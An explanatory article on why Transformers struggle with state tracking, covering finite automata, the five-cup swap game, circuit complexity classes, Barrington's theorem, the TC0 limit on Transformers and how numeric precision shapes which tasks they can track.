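# State tracking in Transformers: why they struggle to follow long sequences of updates

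## What is state tracking, and how does a Transformer read a sequence?

State tracking is the task of working out a system's current state from its starting state and the sequence of updates since. Computer scientists studied it under other names long before modern neural networks, because it is what a finite automaton, one of the simplest models of a computer, does. It is now a test case for the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Transformers often give the right state after a short run of updates but the wrong one after a long run, even when each update is trivial. Part of the reason is that a Transformer processes its whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it computes in sequence doesn't grow with the number of updates.

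In a street game that illustrates state tracking, five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, and so on for eight swaps. A bystander has to name the final order.

| Swap | Places | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | ABCDE |
| 1 | (1,2) | BACDE |
| 2 | (2,3) | BCADE |
| 3 | (3,4) | BCDAE |
| 4 | (4,5) | BCDEA |
| 5 | (1,2) | CBDEA |
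| 6 | (3,4) | CBEDA |
| 7 | (2,3) | CEBDA |
| 8 | (1,5) | AEBDC |

The bystander only has to remember the current row, not the swaps that led to it. But they can't skip any swap, because the instructions name places rather than cups, so what a swap does to a particular cup depends on everything before it. Skipping the first swap and applying the other seven would give the wrong row, BEADC.

Updates of this kind are common in ordinary text. The Python line `a, c = c, e` sets `a` to the old value of `c` and `c` to the old value of `e`. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a run of such lines to show that predicting the next piece of a program can require its variables' whole history. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a story in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and then Alice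 and Carl trade. The paper also proves that chess contains the cup game, by translating each rearrangement of five objects into a series of moves that rearranges five pieces. The proof assumes a notation that gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the board easier to follow.

### Automata, regular languages and word problems

A finite automaton has four parts, which Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write as a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$ and a transition function $\delta$. The function takes the current state and the next symbol and returns the new state, so an input $x_1, \dots, x_n$ drives the automaton through

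$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, n.$$

For the cups, the alphabet is the ten possible swaps of two places, the states are the 120 possible orders of five cups, and the starting state is ABCDE. The table above shows a run of this automaton.

The smallest interesting automaton has two states and computes parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It starts in the state "even", stays in its current state when it reads a 0, and changes state when it reads a 1. On the string 1011, its states after each bit are odd, odd, even and odd. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal compare this to a light switch, with 1 for flipping the switch and 0 for leaving it alone.

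The literature also describes this task in two other ways, and theorems about one description carry over to the others. The first is as a regular language, which is the set of strings that leave some automaton in one of a chosen set of states. The strings with an odd number of ones form one such language. Anyone who can run the automaton can decide whether a string belongs to the language by checking the last state. Anyone who can decide membership can also find the last state by asking one yes-or-no question per state. For the cups, that means 120 questions such as "does this sequence end in AEBDC?"

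The other alternative is the word problem: given a sequence of operations from a fixed finite set, name the single operation they amount to. The eight swaps together amount to one rearrangement. It leaves the cups in places 1 and 4 alone, moves the cup in place 5 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3 and the one in place 3 to place 5. That holds whatever stood in the row at the start, so VWXYZ would become VZWYX. (The "word" here is the sequence of operations; the name comes from algebra.)

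We can turn an automaton into a word problem by treating each symbol as a function that sends every state to its successor, composing the functions along the string, and applying the result to the starting state. These functions are the operations of the word problem, and with $|Q|$ states there are at most $|Q|^{|Q|}$ of them, so the set is finite. We can turn a word problem into an automaton by using the operations as states. The automaton starts at "do nothing", and each new operation moves it to the combined operation so far. The work per symbol in either translation doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, which is what matters for questions about long sequences.

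The word problem most often used as the hard case is that of S5, the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Any rearrangement can be made from swaps, so the cup game is an everyday version of the S5 word problem. Parity is the same game with two cups, and Grazzi and colleagues call it the S2 word problem. With two cups, the result depends only on the number of swaps, but with five it also depends on their order. For example, (1,2) followed by (2,3) turns ABCDE into BCADE, while (2,3) followed by (1,2) gives CABDE. Order-dependence alone doesn't make a problem hard. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) distinguishes four levels of difficulty and places S5 in the top one.

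### What happens inside a Transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. Suppose each swap in the cup game is one token. The network turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without the second vector, the network would have little information about the tokens' order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer for machine translation, used vectors of 512 numbers.

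The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original encoder and decoder alike. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position $i$ the layer computes three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to average the values:

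$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. If one weight is close to 1, position $i$ in effect copies information from a single other position; if the weights are equal, it receives an average over many. A layer runs several such operations side by side, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The second part of the layer is a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing between positions.

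The restriction $j \le i$ in the formula is called causal masking. It lets position $i$ use information only from itself and earlier positions. Language models need the mask because they are trained to predict the next token at every position of a text at once, and without it the token being predicted would be available as input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To generate longer text, the model appends the token it has produced and runs again.

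A Transformer computes its layers one after another, but the hardware can process all positions within a layer at once. The output at position 8, for example, depends on the vectors that the previous layer produced at positions 1 to 8, not on what the current layer computes at position 7. Suppose a Transformer tried to play the cup game as the bystander does. The first layer could work out BACDE at position 1. The second could fetch that row to position 2 and apply the swap (2,3) to get BCADE. The third could carry BCADE to position 3, and so on, until AEBDC appeared at position 8 in the eighth layer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, call this the sequential algorithm. It advances one update per layer, so a hundred swaps would take about a hundred layers, and the number of layers does not change after training. More efficient methods exist, but they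 must also fit within that fixed number of layers.

The usual term for the number of steps that must happen one after another is depth. A Transformer's depth is proportional to its number of layers, whatever the length of the input. A recurrent network, the older design that Transformers largely displaced, has a depth that grows with the input. It carries a memory vector $h$ of fixed size from token to token and updates it with the same learned function $g$ each time:

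$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

This has the same form as the automaton's rule. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a recurrent network can simulate any automaton by building the transition function into $g$. For parity, the memory can be a single number $h$, which stays the same when the bit is 0 and becomes $1 - h$ when the bit is 1. For the cups, the memory holds the current row, and one layer can handle any number of swaps.

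Recurrence is slow because step 8,000 cannot start before step 7,999 has finished, and Vaswani and colleagues gave it up so that training could make better use of parallel hardware. The two designs also encourage different ways of tracking state. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, observe that a recurrent network has only its memory to work from, so it has to apply each update to the state when the update arrives. A Transformer keeps the entire input available, so it can put off this work and recompute the state from the full history at every position, and nothing in its design pushes it to learn a single update step that it can reuse.

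### Circuits as a measure of sequential work

Theorists compare networks with Boolean circuits to state precisely what a fixed number of steps can compute. A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$, and theorists study how size and depth grow with $n$. Three classes come up repeatedly, all of which limit size to polynomial growth, meaning no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

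AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. For example, a single OR gate can check whether a string of any length contains a 1. In state-tracking terms, this is like tracking an alarm that can be set off but never reset. Parity is not in AC0.

TC0 also keeps the depth constant but adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least (or at most) $k$ of their inputs are 1. These gates make parity easy to compute. For each odd number $k$, one gate checks whether at least $k$ bits are 1, another checks whether at most $k$ are, and an AND gate combines the two results. A final OR gate then combines the results for all odd $k$. For a string of 1,000 bits this takes 1,501 gates, and the depth is three for any length.

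NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow only as fast as the logarithm of $n$. The S5 word problem is in NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 updates need about ten rounds. Barrington proved in the 1980s that the S5 word problem is also as hard as any problem in NC1, because simple circuits can translate every problem in the class into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects.

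Every AC0 problem is in TC0, and every TC0 problem is in NC1. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 because parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. Most theorists believe that TC0 is also strictly smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it, and a constant-depth counting circuit for the cup game would show that the two are equal. This question matters for language models because *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that Transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0.

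Precision is the number of bits the network uses to store each number. Real systems fix it, typically at 16 or 32 bits. Logarithmic precision grows like $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, which is just enough to give every position its own label. That takes 10 bits for 1,024 tokens and 20 for about a million. Theorists often prefer this more generous assumption because fixed precision breaks attention artificially on very long inputs. As Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024) explain in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a position cannot spread its attention evenly over a long enough string if the weights, each $1/n$, all round down to zero.

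### Expressivity, learnability and length generalization

Circuit results concern expressivity, or what a kind of network could compute with the best possible weights. Learnability is whether training finds those weights. Parity is a task that Transformers can express but may fail to learn. Liu and colleagues construct a single-layer Transformer that computes parity at a given length, in which attention adds up the bits and the feed-forward part works out whether the sum is odd. Yet Strobl and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which Transformers failed to learn parity on strings of between 2 and 50 bits. A proof that no suitable weights exist therefore rules out learning them, but a proof that they exist doesn't show that training will find them.

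Length generalization, a stricter test of what a network has learned, means staying correct on sequences longer than any in the training data. There are $10^8$ sequences of eight swaps, so a large network might get them all right partly by storing cases. There are $10^{20}$ sequences of twenty swaps, and a network that relies on stored cases, or on a method that only works up to length eight, will fail on them with no earlier sign of trouble. Ebrahimi and colleagues accept that a developer could in principle train on every length users will need, but point out that nobody can easily say how much data that would take, or how fast the amount grows with the length of the sequences and the number of states.

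## Why does parallel processing limit what a Transformer can compute?

A Transformer has a fixed number of sequential steps, but it could still solve the cup game if some parallel method needed only a few. The argument against such a method combines two results from the previous section: Merrill and Sabharwal's proof of the TC0 limit on Transformers, and Barrington's theorem about S5.

Merrill and Sabharwal called the idea behind their result the parallelism tradeoff. The parallelism that makes Transformers quick to train also limits them, because a model that finishes in a constant number of parallel rounds can only solve problems that can be solved that way. They conjectured but did not prove that any other architecture as parallel as the Transformer will have similar limits. If so, the problem would be hard to avoid, because training at very large scale relies on parallel hardware. They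 also suggested that the restriction might help learning by leaving fewer functions to choose between, but they had no evidence for this.

### How a circuit can imitate a Transformer

The proof replaces each part of the network with a circuit and shows that the circuits' depth does not depend on the input length $n$. It assumes that the vector at each position takes up at most $c \log_2 n$ bits in total, for some constant $c$. That is enough to store a few position numbers but not the whole sequence, because a list of $n$ swaps, each one of ten kinds, takes about $3.3n$ bits. If numbers could instead have unlimited digits, attention could pack the whole sequence into a single number at the last position, and a powerful enough feed-forward network could then do all the tracking there.

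The feed-forward network is the easy part to turn into a circuit. Its input vector of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible values, so a circuit can store the whole function as a table. The table has one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 when the input matches. It also has one OR gate for each output bit, which takes the outputs of the AND gates for all inputs where that bit should be 1. Counting the NOT gates on the inputs, the depth is three. With 1,024 tokens and $c = 2$, the table needs about a million AND gates, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples that number.

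Attention is harder because it combines information from all $n$ positions, which together hold far too many bits for a table. At position $i$ the layer has to compute

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \frac{s_{ij}}{Z_i}\, v_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_j s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the positive score for positions $i$ and $j$, before the layer scales the scores to sum to one. The circuit for one layer works as follows:

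1. For all $j$ at once, a table looks up $s_{ij}$ from the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$.
2. An addition circuit sums the $n$ scores to give $Z_i$.
3. For all $j$ at once, a table looks up the product $(s_{ij}/Z_i)\,v_j$.
4. Another addition circuit sums the $n$ products.
5. A table applies the feed-forward network to the result.

The circuit needs threshold gates for the additions. With only AND and OR gates, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can't add $n$ numbers, because the last binary digit of a sum of $n$ bits is their parity, which such a circuit can't compute. Threshold gates can count, and they have long been known to make this addition possible within the same limits. Merrill and Sabharwal extended this result to the floating-point numbers used in neural networks. Their circuit converts each number to a long integer, adds the integers exactly and rounds once at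 the end. A real computer may instead round after every addition. Strobl and colleagues point out that such choices could affect what a network can compute, though theorists don't yet know how.

If an addition circuit has depth $a$, the three tables and two additions give each layer a depth of $9 + 2a$. Another table of depth three turns each token and its position into the first vector, so a network with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

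$$3 + L\,(9 + 2a).$$

For six layers, the circuit depth is $57 + 12a$ regardless of input length. Only the number of gates grows with input length, and this growth is polynomial, so the whole network is in TC0.

Since a table can hold any function, the result covers every setting of the weights and every way of scoring attention, including replacements for the exponential in the attention formula. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a stricter version, in which one program with very little memory can generate the right circuit for any input length. This requirement rules out families with an unrelated circuit for each length, which could have the answers to problems that no algorithm can solve built into them. It also let them compare Transformers with ordinary algorithms and find limits well beyond state tracking. Under standard assumptions, a Transformer with logarithmic precision cannot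 exactly solve systems of linear equations at every length, or decide whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given string.

They also asked how close this limit is to what Transformers can do. They built a network with $2d$ layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth $d$, provided the input describes the circuit as well as the data. So a Transformer can carry out any TC0 computation if it is given the circuit. They left open whether Transformers can carry out all TC0 computations without that description.

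### A simpler Transformer that cannot do parity

Theorists had already proved a stronger limit for a simpler kind of network. In hard attention, a position copies from the single position with the highest score, or from the leftmost one if there is a tie, instead of averaging over the others. According to Strobl and colleagues, Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that this kind of network cannot compute parity, and Yiding Hao and colleagues proved in 2022 that everything it computes lies in AC0.

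The AC0 result holds because choosing a maximum requires no addition. A circuit can compare every pair of scores at once, then use one AND gate per position to check whether that position has the highest score. Each copying operation then brings in information from just one other position, so after a fixed number of layers, each vector depends on a fixed number of tokens and can be computed with a lookup table.

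The proof that parity is outside AC0 doesn't rely on any unproved assumption. It starts by fixing most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs will probably receive a 0 and become constant, and an OR gate with many inputs will probably receive a 1, so the circuit simplifies enough to lose a layer of gates. Parity doesn't simplify this way, because fixing some bits leaves the parity of the others or its opposite. After enough rounds, an OR of small ANDs would have to compute the parity of many bits, which is impossible because each AND would have to include every remaining bit. If an AND left out a bit, then whenever that AND output 1, flipping the bit would change the parity but not the circuit's output.

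*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) turns this argument into a proof that a computer can check. The proof confirms that a depth-$d$ circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs about $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}}$ gates to compute the parity of $n$ bits, up to a constant in the exponent. At depth two, 100 bits take $2^{99}$ AND gates, about $6 \times 10^{29}$. The depth-three counting circuit from the previous section needs 151 gates for the same 100 bits.

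Ordinary attention can count because it can average, so a Transformer with logarithmic precision can compute parity. Counting does not appear to be enough for the cup game.

### How five cups can act as logic gates

Barrington's proof shows how to turn any NC1 circuit into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and it rests on a short calculation. Let (12345) stand for the rearrangement that moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and so on, with the cup in place 5 going to place 1. Then, applied from left to right,

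$$(12345)\,(13542)\,(54321)\,(24531) = (13254).$$

Here (54321) undoes (12345), and (24531) undoes (13542). If the order of rearrangements didn't matter, all four would cancel and leave the row unchanged.

Now take two bits, $x$ and $y$. Apply (12345) and (54321) only if $x = 1$, and apply (13542) and (24531) only if $y = 1$. The row of cups changes as follows:

| $x$ | $y$ | (12345) if $x=1$ | (13542) if $y=1$ | (54321) if $x=1$ | (24531) if $y=1$ |
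|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ABCDE | ABCDE | ABCDE | ABCDE |
| 0 | 1 | ABCDE | BDAEC | BDAEC | ABCDE |
| 1 | 0 | EABCD | EABCD | ABCDE | ABCDE |
| 1 | 1 | EABCD | ACEDB | CEDBA | DCAEB |

If either bit is 0, the remaining rearrangements cancel and the row ends in its starting order. If both are 1, the row ends up as DCAEB. So anyone who knows the final row also knows the value of "$x$ AND $y$".

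We can nest these gates because the output has the same form as the inputs, with a cycle through all five places if the answer is true and no change if it is false. The output cycle is (13254) while the next gate may expect (12345), but relabelling the places beforehand and restoring the labels afterwards turns any five-place cycle into any other. To make a NOT gate, we add the reverse of the output cycle at the end, so a true result cancels to no change and a false one leaves a cycle. Both adjustments merge into neighbouring rearrangements, so they don't make the sequence longer. AND and NOT together are enough to build any circuit.

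Each AND gate uses each of its inputs twice, so a circuit of depth $d$ becomes a sequence of at most $4^d$ rearrangements. For a circuit of depth 10 on 1,024 bits, the limit is about a million. An NC1 circuit has depth $k \log_2 n$ for some constant $k$, so it needs at most $n^{2k}$ rearrangements, which is polynomial in $n$.

The translation is trivial, since each step depends on a single input bit, which determines which of two rearrangements to use. If a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision could solve the S5 word problem at every length, then by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, a TC0 circuit could solve it too. Putting the translation in front of that circuit would give a TC0 circuit for every problem in NC1. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no such Transformer exists, whatever its weights. The construction needs at least five cups. With two, order makes no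 difference, so the four steps always cancel. With three or four, everything cancels after a few levels of nesting.

### Is TC0 really smaller than NC1?

Separating TC0 from NC1 means showing that some NC1 problem needs more than polynomially many wires in constant-depth threshold circuits, and the known bounds are far too weak for that. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open when its compiler last checked it on 10 August 2026. According to the entry, the best bound of this kind is that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires to compute parity, with $c \approx 2.41$. For a million bits and depth 10, this is only about 0.2% more than one wire per bit.

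A much smaller improvement would be enough, though, as the cup game shows. Suppose circuits of constant depth and size $n^k$ could solve the word problem. We could cut a long sequence into blocks of length $n^{1/r}$, use a small circuit on each block, and repeat this on the results for $r$ rounds. The depth would still be constant, and the total size would be roughly $n^{1 + (k-1)/r}$, which gets as close to $n$ as we like for large $r$. So to rule out such circuits, it would be enough to prove that the problem needs $n^{1.01}$ wires at every constant depth. According to the entry, this kind of argument is due to Allender and Koucký (2010), and a 2019 result of Chen and Tell implies that a bound like the one for parity would also be enough if it held for an NC1-complete problem and for every $c > 1$ instead of only 2.41.

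The method that worked for AC0 doesn't carry over to TC0. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that arguments of that type rely on an easily checked property that random functions have and functions with small circuits lack. TC0 circuits can apparently compute functions that no efficient test can tell apart from random ones, and if so, no such property exists for TC0. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still describes superpolynomial bounds for TC0 as "a central open problem" and notes that strong bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three.

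Whether TC0 equals NC1 could be settled at any time, because AI systems have been resolving famous problems in complexity theory since the autumn of 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists the results OpenAI has released in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). As of 7 October, the list had 40 entries in theoretical computer science, and none had TC0 or NC1 in its title. In late November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the Computational Complexity blog explains that this doesn't imply the matching statement about Boolean circuits, since algebraic circuits could be much weaker. Even a proof of the Boolean statement, which is about counting the solutions of NP problems, wouldn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

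A proof that OpenAI posted on 24 November comes closer, because it implies that ordinary Boolean circuits, built from two-input gates, need more than linearly many gates to check whether a list contains a repeat. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied a computer-checked version of the step from OpenAI's theorem to such circuits. But this problem cannot separate TC0 from NC1, because it is already in AC0. A circuit can find repeats by comparing all pairs of items at once, which takes constant depth and polynomial size.

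There is also some reason to be cautious about the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. Since 1999, theorists had based many results on the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved it false in October. That result has no direct bearing on TC0 and NC1, but it shows that a hardness assumption can be wrong even after decades of scrutiny. If TC0 did equal NC1, this section's argument against Transformers would fail. Transformers still might not be able to solve the cup game, let alone learn to, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can compute.

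Experts disagree about how soon such proofs will arrive. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), doesn't expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP "by man or machine". Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), feels that one "is not far". A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the question about Transformers, since TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P.

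### Do the results matter if every real input is finite?

Theorems about circuit classes concern inputs of unlimited length, which no real model receives. With a fixed maximum length, there are finitely many possible inputs, and a big enough table could hold all the answers. One could therefore object that the theorems don't rule out anything useful in practice. Strobl and colleagues reply that the maximum keeps growing, and in 2024 gave GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens as an example. But a bigger network could handle each new maximum, so what matters is how much bigger it has to be.

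The cup game gives a feel for the numbers. A circuit can represent a rearrangement by 25 bits, one for each pair of places, where a bit is 1 if the cup in one place goes to the other. To combine $m$ rearrangements in one round, the circuit can check every route that a cup might take through the places in between. This takes depth two and $5^{m+1}$ AND gates. For a sequence of 1,024 rearrangements, the options include:

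| Rearrangements combined at a time | Rounds | Depth | AND gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 2 | about $3 \times 10^{716}$ |
| 32 | 2 | 4 | about $4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | about 1.1 million |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | about 128,000 |

A small increase in depth greatly reduces the number of gates needed. If the depth stays fixed while the sequence gets longer, the number of gates in this design grows extremely fast. Threshold gates might do better, but assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1 amounts to assuming that, at any fixed depth, their number would still have to grow faster than every polynomial in the sequence length. No constant-factor increase in size would then be enough for each doubling of the length. In a Transformer with a fixed number of layers, the vectors would have to get wider at that rate. Adding layers as the sequence grows would require a far smaller network.

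This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't give the sequence length at which a particular model will fail, because growth faster than every polynomial can start very slowly. For parity and AC0, by contrast, the lower bound is an explicit formula. Present-day networks are also so wide that the proof's premise fits them poorly on shorter sequences. A vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits, enough to record more than 2,400 swaps, so a single position could in theory store the whole input. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their result does not rule out practical Transformers solving hard problems when $n$ is fairly small.

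The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for a model that loses track after twenty or fifty updates. It doesn't explain failures to learn parity either, because suitable weights for parity exist. Strobl and colleagues nevertheless cite these failures as a sign that the theory matters at modest lengths.

### Approximate answers, learning and written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their negative results concern exact solutions, but for the S5 word problem these results also leave little room for a network that is usually right. Given any sequence of rearrangements, we can insert a random one after each step and undo it at the start of the next. If we merge each insertion with its neighbours, we get a sequence that looks completely random but has the same overall effect, apart from the last insertion, which we can undo at the end. A network that is right on 90% of random sequences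 will therefore be right on 90% of these randomized copies, whatever the original sequence was. A majority vote over many copies would then almost always be correct, and both the randomizing and the voting can be done in TC0. So constant-depth circuits that were right on 90% of random sequences at every length would also make TC0 equal to NC1.

The theorem applies to all possible weights, including any that training finds, but it doesn't help predict which TC0 problems a Transformer will learn or how much data it will need. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that the network answers in a single forward pass, which excludes models that read back their own output, as a chatbot does when it writes out its reasoning. Each token such a model writes adds another forward pass, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

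## Which kinds of state can a Transformer follow in principle?

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no Transformer can solve the five-cup game at every length in a single forward pass, but this limit doesn't rule out the two-cup game, which is parity. Most state tracking in programs and ordinary text is unlike either game and involves tasks such as checking whether an event has happened yet or finding the latest value of a variable. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a theorem in 1965 that can be used to classify all such tasks by breaking each one into a few kinds of simple machine. What a Transformer can track then depends on which of these machines it can imitate, and that depends mostly on the precision of its numbers.

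### Breaking a task into simple machines

The theorem is about cascades. In a cascade, several machines stand in a line and all read the same input. Each machine can also use the current states of the machines before it in the line, but not of those after it. Krohn and Rhodes proved that for any finite automaton there is a cascade that imitates it, built only from these kinds of machine:

- a write-once register, which an update can fill once and nothing can change afterwards;
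- an overwritable register, which holds one of two values, and which an update can set to either value or leave alone;
- a counter modulo a prime $p$, which holds a number from 0 to $p-1$ and starts again from 0 when it passes $p-1$;
- an irreducible group other than a counter, which is a set of reversible operations that no cascade of smaller machines can imitate. The smallest is the set of 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

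The write-once register is a special case of the overwritable one, but it has its own entry because the tasks that need only write-once registers form a natural class. Any groups in the cascade come from the task itself, so registers are enough if repeating a series of updates never makes the state cycle from one repetition to the next.

The cup game with three cups shows how a cascade works. The cups are numbered A = 0, B = 1 and C = 2. One counter, modulo 2, records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. A second, modulo 3, holds the number of the cup in place 1. The swap (1,2) changes the second counter by 1, (1,3) changes it by 2 and (2,3) leaves it unchanged. The change is added if the number of earlier swaps is even and subtracted if it is odd. The two counters determine the whole row, because the cups follow the cyclic order ABC after an even number of swaps and CBA after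 an odd number. Starting from ABC, the swaps (1,2), (2,3) and (1,2) produce the rows BAC, BCA and CBA. The second counter goes from 0 to 0 + 1 = 1, then 1 − 0 = 1, then 1 + 1 = 2, which matches cup C being in place 1 at the end.

So the cup in place 1 is given by the alternating sum $c_1 - c_2 + c_3 - c_4 + \dots$ modulo 3, where $c_t$ is the number for swap $t$. A network can add all the terms at once, even though the order of the swaps matters.

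Four cups need four counters, modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2. With five cups, one counter can still track whether the number of swaps is odd or even, but the 60 even rearrangements can't be broken down any further. In a cascade of $k$ counters, the do-and-undo sequences from Barrington's construction always cancel once they are nested $k$ deep. With five cups, some of these sequences never cancel, however deeply they are nested, so no cascade of counters can follow them.

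### Four levels of difficulty

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the paper by Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, sorts tasks by the machines their cascades need and matches each level to a kind of program statement:

| Level | Example | Machines in the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4` | write-once registers |
| aperiodic | `x = 4`, then `x = 2` | overwritable registers |
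| soluble | `x = x + 5` | overwritable registers and counters |
| general | `x, y = y, x` | any |

Each level contains the ones listed before it. A task is r-trivial if its automaton never returns to a state it has left, like a checklist whose boxes can't be unticked. It is aperiodic if repeating any series of updates eventually stops changing the state, meaning that every operation $u$ satisfies $u^n = u^{n+1}$ for some $n$. Assignment is aperiodic because setting `x` to 4 twice is the same as setting it once, but addition is not, since adding 5 changes `x` every time.

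The update `x = x + 5` is a finite task only if `x` wraps around at some maximum, because an automaton has finitely many states. If `x` wraps at 12, the cascade has counters modulo 2, 2 and 3. Swaps reach the general level only when there are at least five variables. With two variables the task is parity, and with three or four it is still soluble, as in the cups example.

The levels line up with circuit classes. The aperiodic word problems are exactly the ones in AC0, and if TC0 and NC1 differ, the soluble ones are exactly the ones in TC0. That already suggests how far a Transformer might get, but it treats all Transformers alike. More detailed results depend on how the network stores and adds its numbers:

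| Precision | How attention adds up | Tasks it can solve at every length | Relies on TC0 ≠ NC1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Very small weights have no effect | Exactly the r-trivial ones | No |
| Fixed | Ordinary floating point, left to right | All r-trivial and some aperiodic ones, but no counters | No |
| Fixed, except inside attention | Accurate sums | All r-trivial and some, but not all, aperiodic ones | No |
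| Logarithmic | Uniform averaging over the top-scoring positions | Exactly the soluble ones | Only for the upper limit |
| Logarithmic | Softmax | None beyond soluble; nobody knows whether it can solve all soluble ones | Only for the upper limit |

The last row is the closest to a standard Transformer whose precision can grow, because it uses softmax, the usual exponential formula for turning attention scores into weights.

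### Why fixed precision gives a memory that cannot go back

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves the result in the first row of the table for Transformers with fixed precision, softmax attention and no position vectors. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) derives the same class in a different way that makes the reason easier to see.

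An attention head computes its output from two running totals over the tokens so far, the sum of the scores and the sum of the values multiplied by their scores. Scores are always positive, so the total score never goes down. With fixed precision, it can go up only a finite number of times before new scores become too small to change it. If the network also ignores the value of any token whose score is too small to change the total, the head's memory changes only when the total score goes up. The head can then never return to an earlier state, which is the defining property of an r-trivial task. Adding layers doesn't remove this limit, because a cascade of machines with this property also has it.

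Such a network can solve every r-trivial task, but this is less obvious because rounding seems to break even the simplest one, the alarm that nobody can reset. Suppose weights below 1/1,000 round to zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier alarms then returns nothing once there are more than 1,000 of them, when the answer should be yes. Li and Cotterell solve this by adding a layer with a head that attends only to alarms where the earlier head returned yes. These are the second alarm to the 1,001st, so there are never more than 1,000, and the new head works however long the sequence gets. It misses only the case of a single earlier alarm, which the earlier head handles correctly, so the feed-forward network combines the two answers with an OR.

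Ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives the network a slightly more powerful memory. If the network keeps three significant digits, adding a token with a score of 0.4 to a total score of 100 leaves the total at 100 after rounding. But if the other running total is at 2.00, the same token can still raise it to 2.40, so the head's output can keep changing after its total score has stopped growing. Nowak and colleagues showed that this effect is enough to build an overwritable register if the network adds its terms from left to right. If the rest of the network can also compute any function between finite sets, the network can solve every aperiodic task.

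Transformers still cannot implement counters, whatever their depth or width. When the same series of tokens repeats again and again, the total score eventually stops growing. From then on, each repetition changes the other total by the same rule, which never reverses the order of two numbers. Under such a rule, the total can move in only one direction. Because it has finitely many possible values, it eventually stops changing, so it cannot alternate forever as parity requires.

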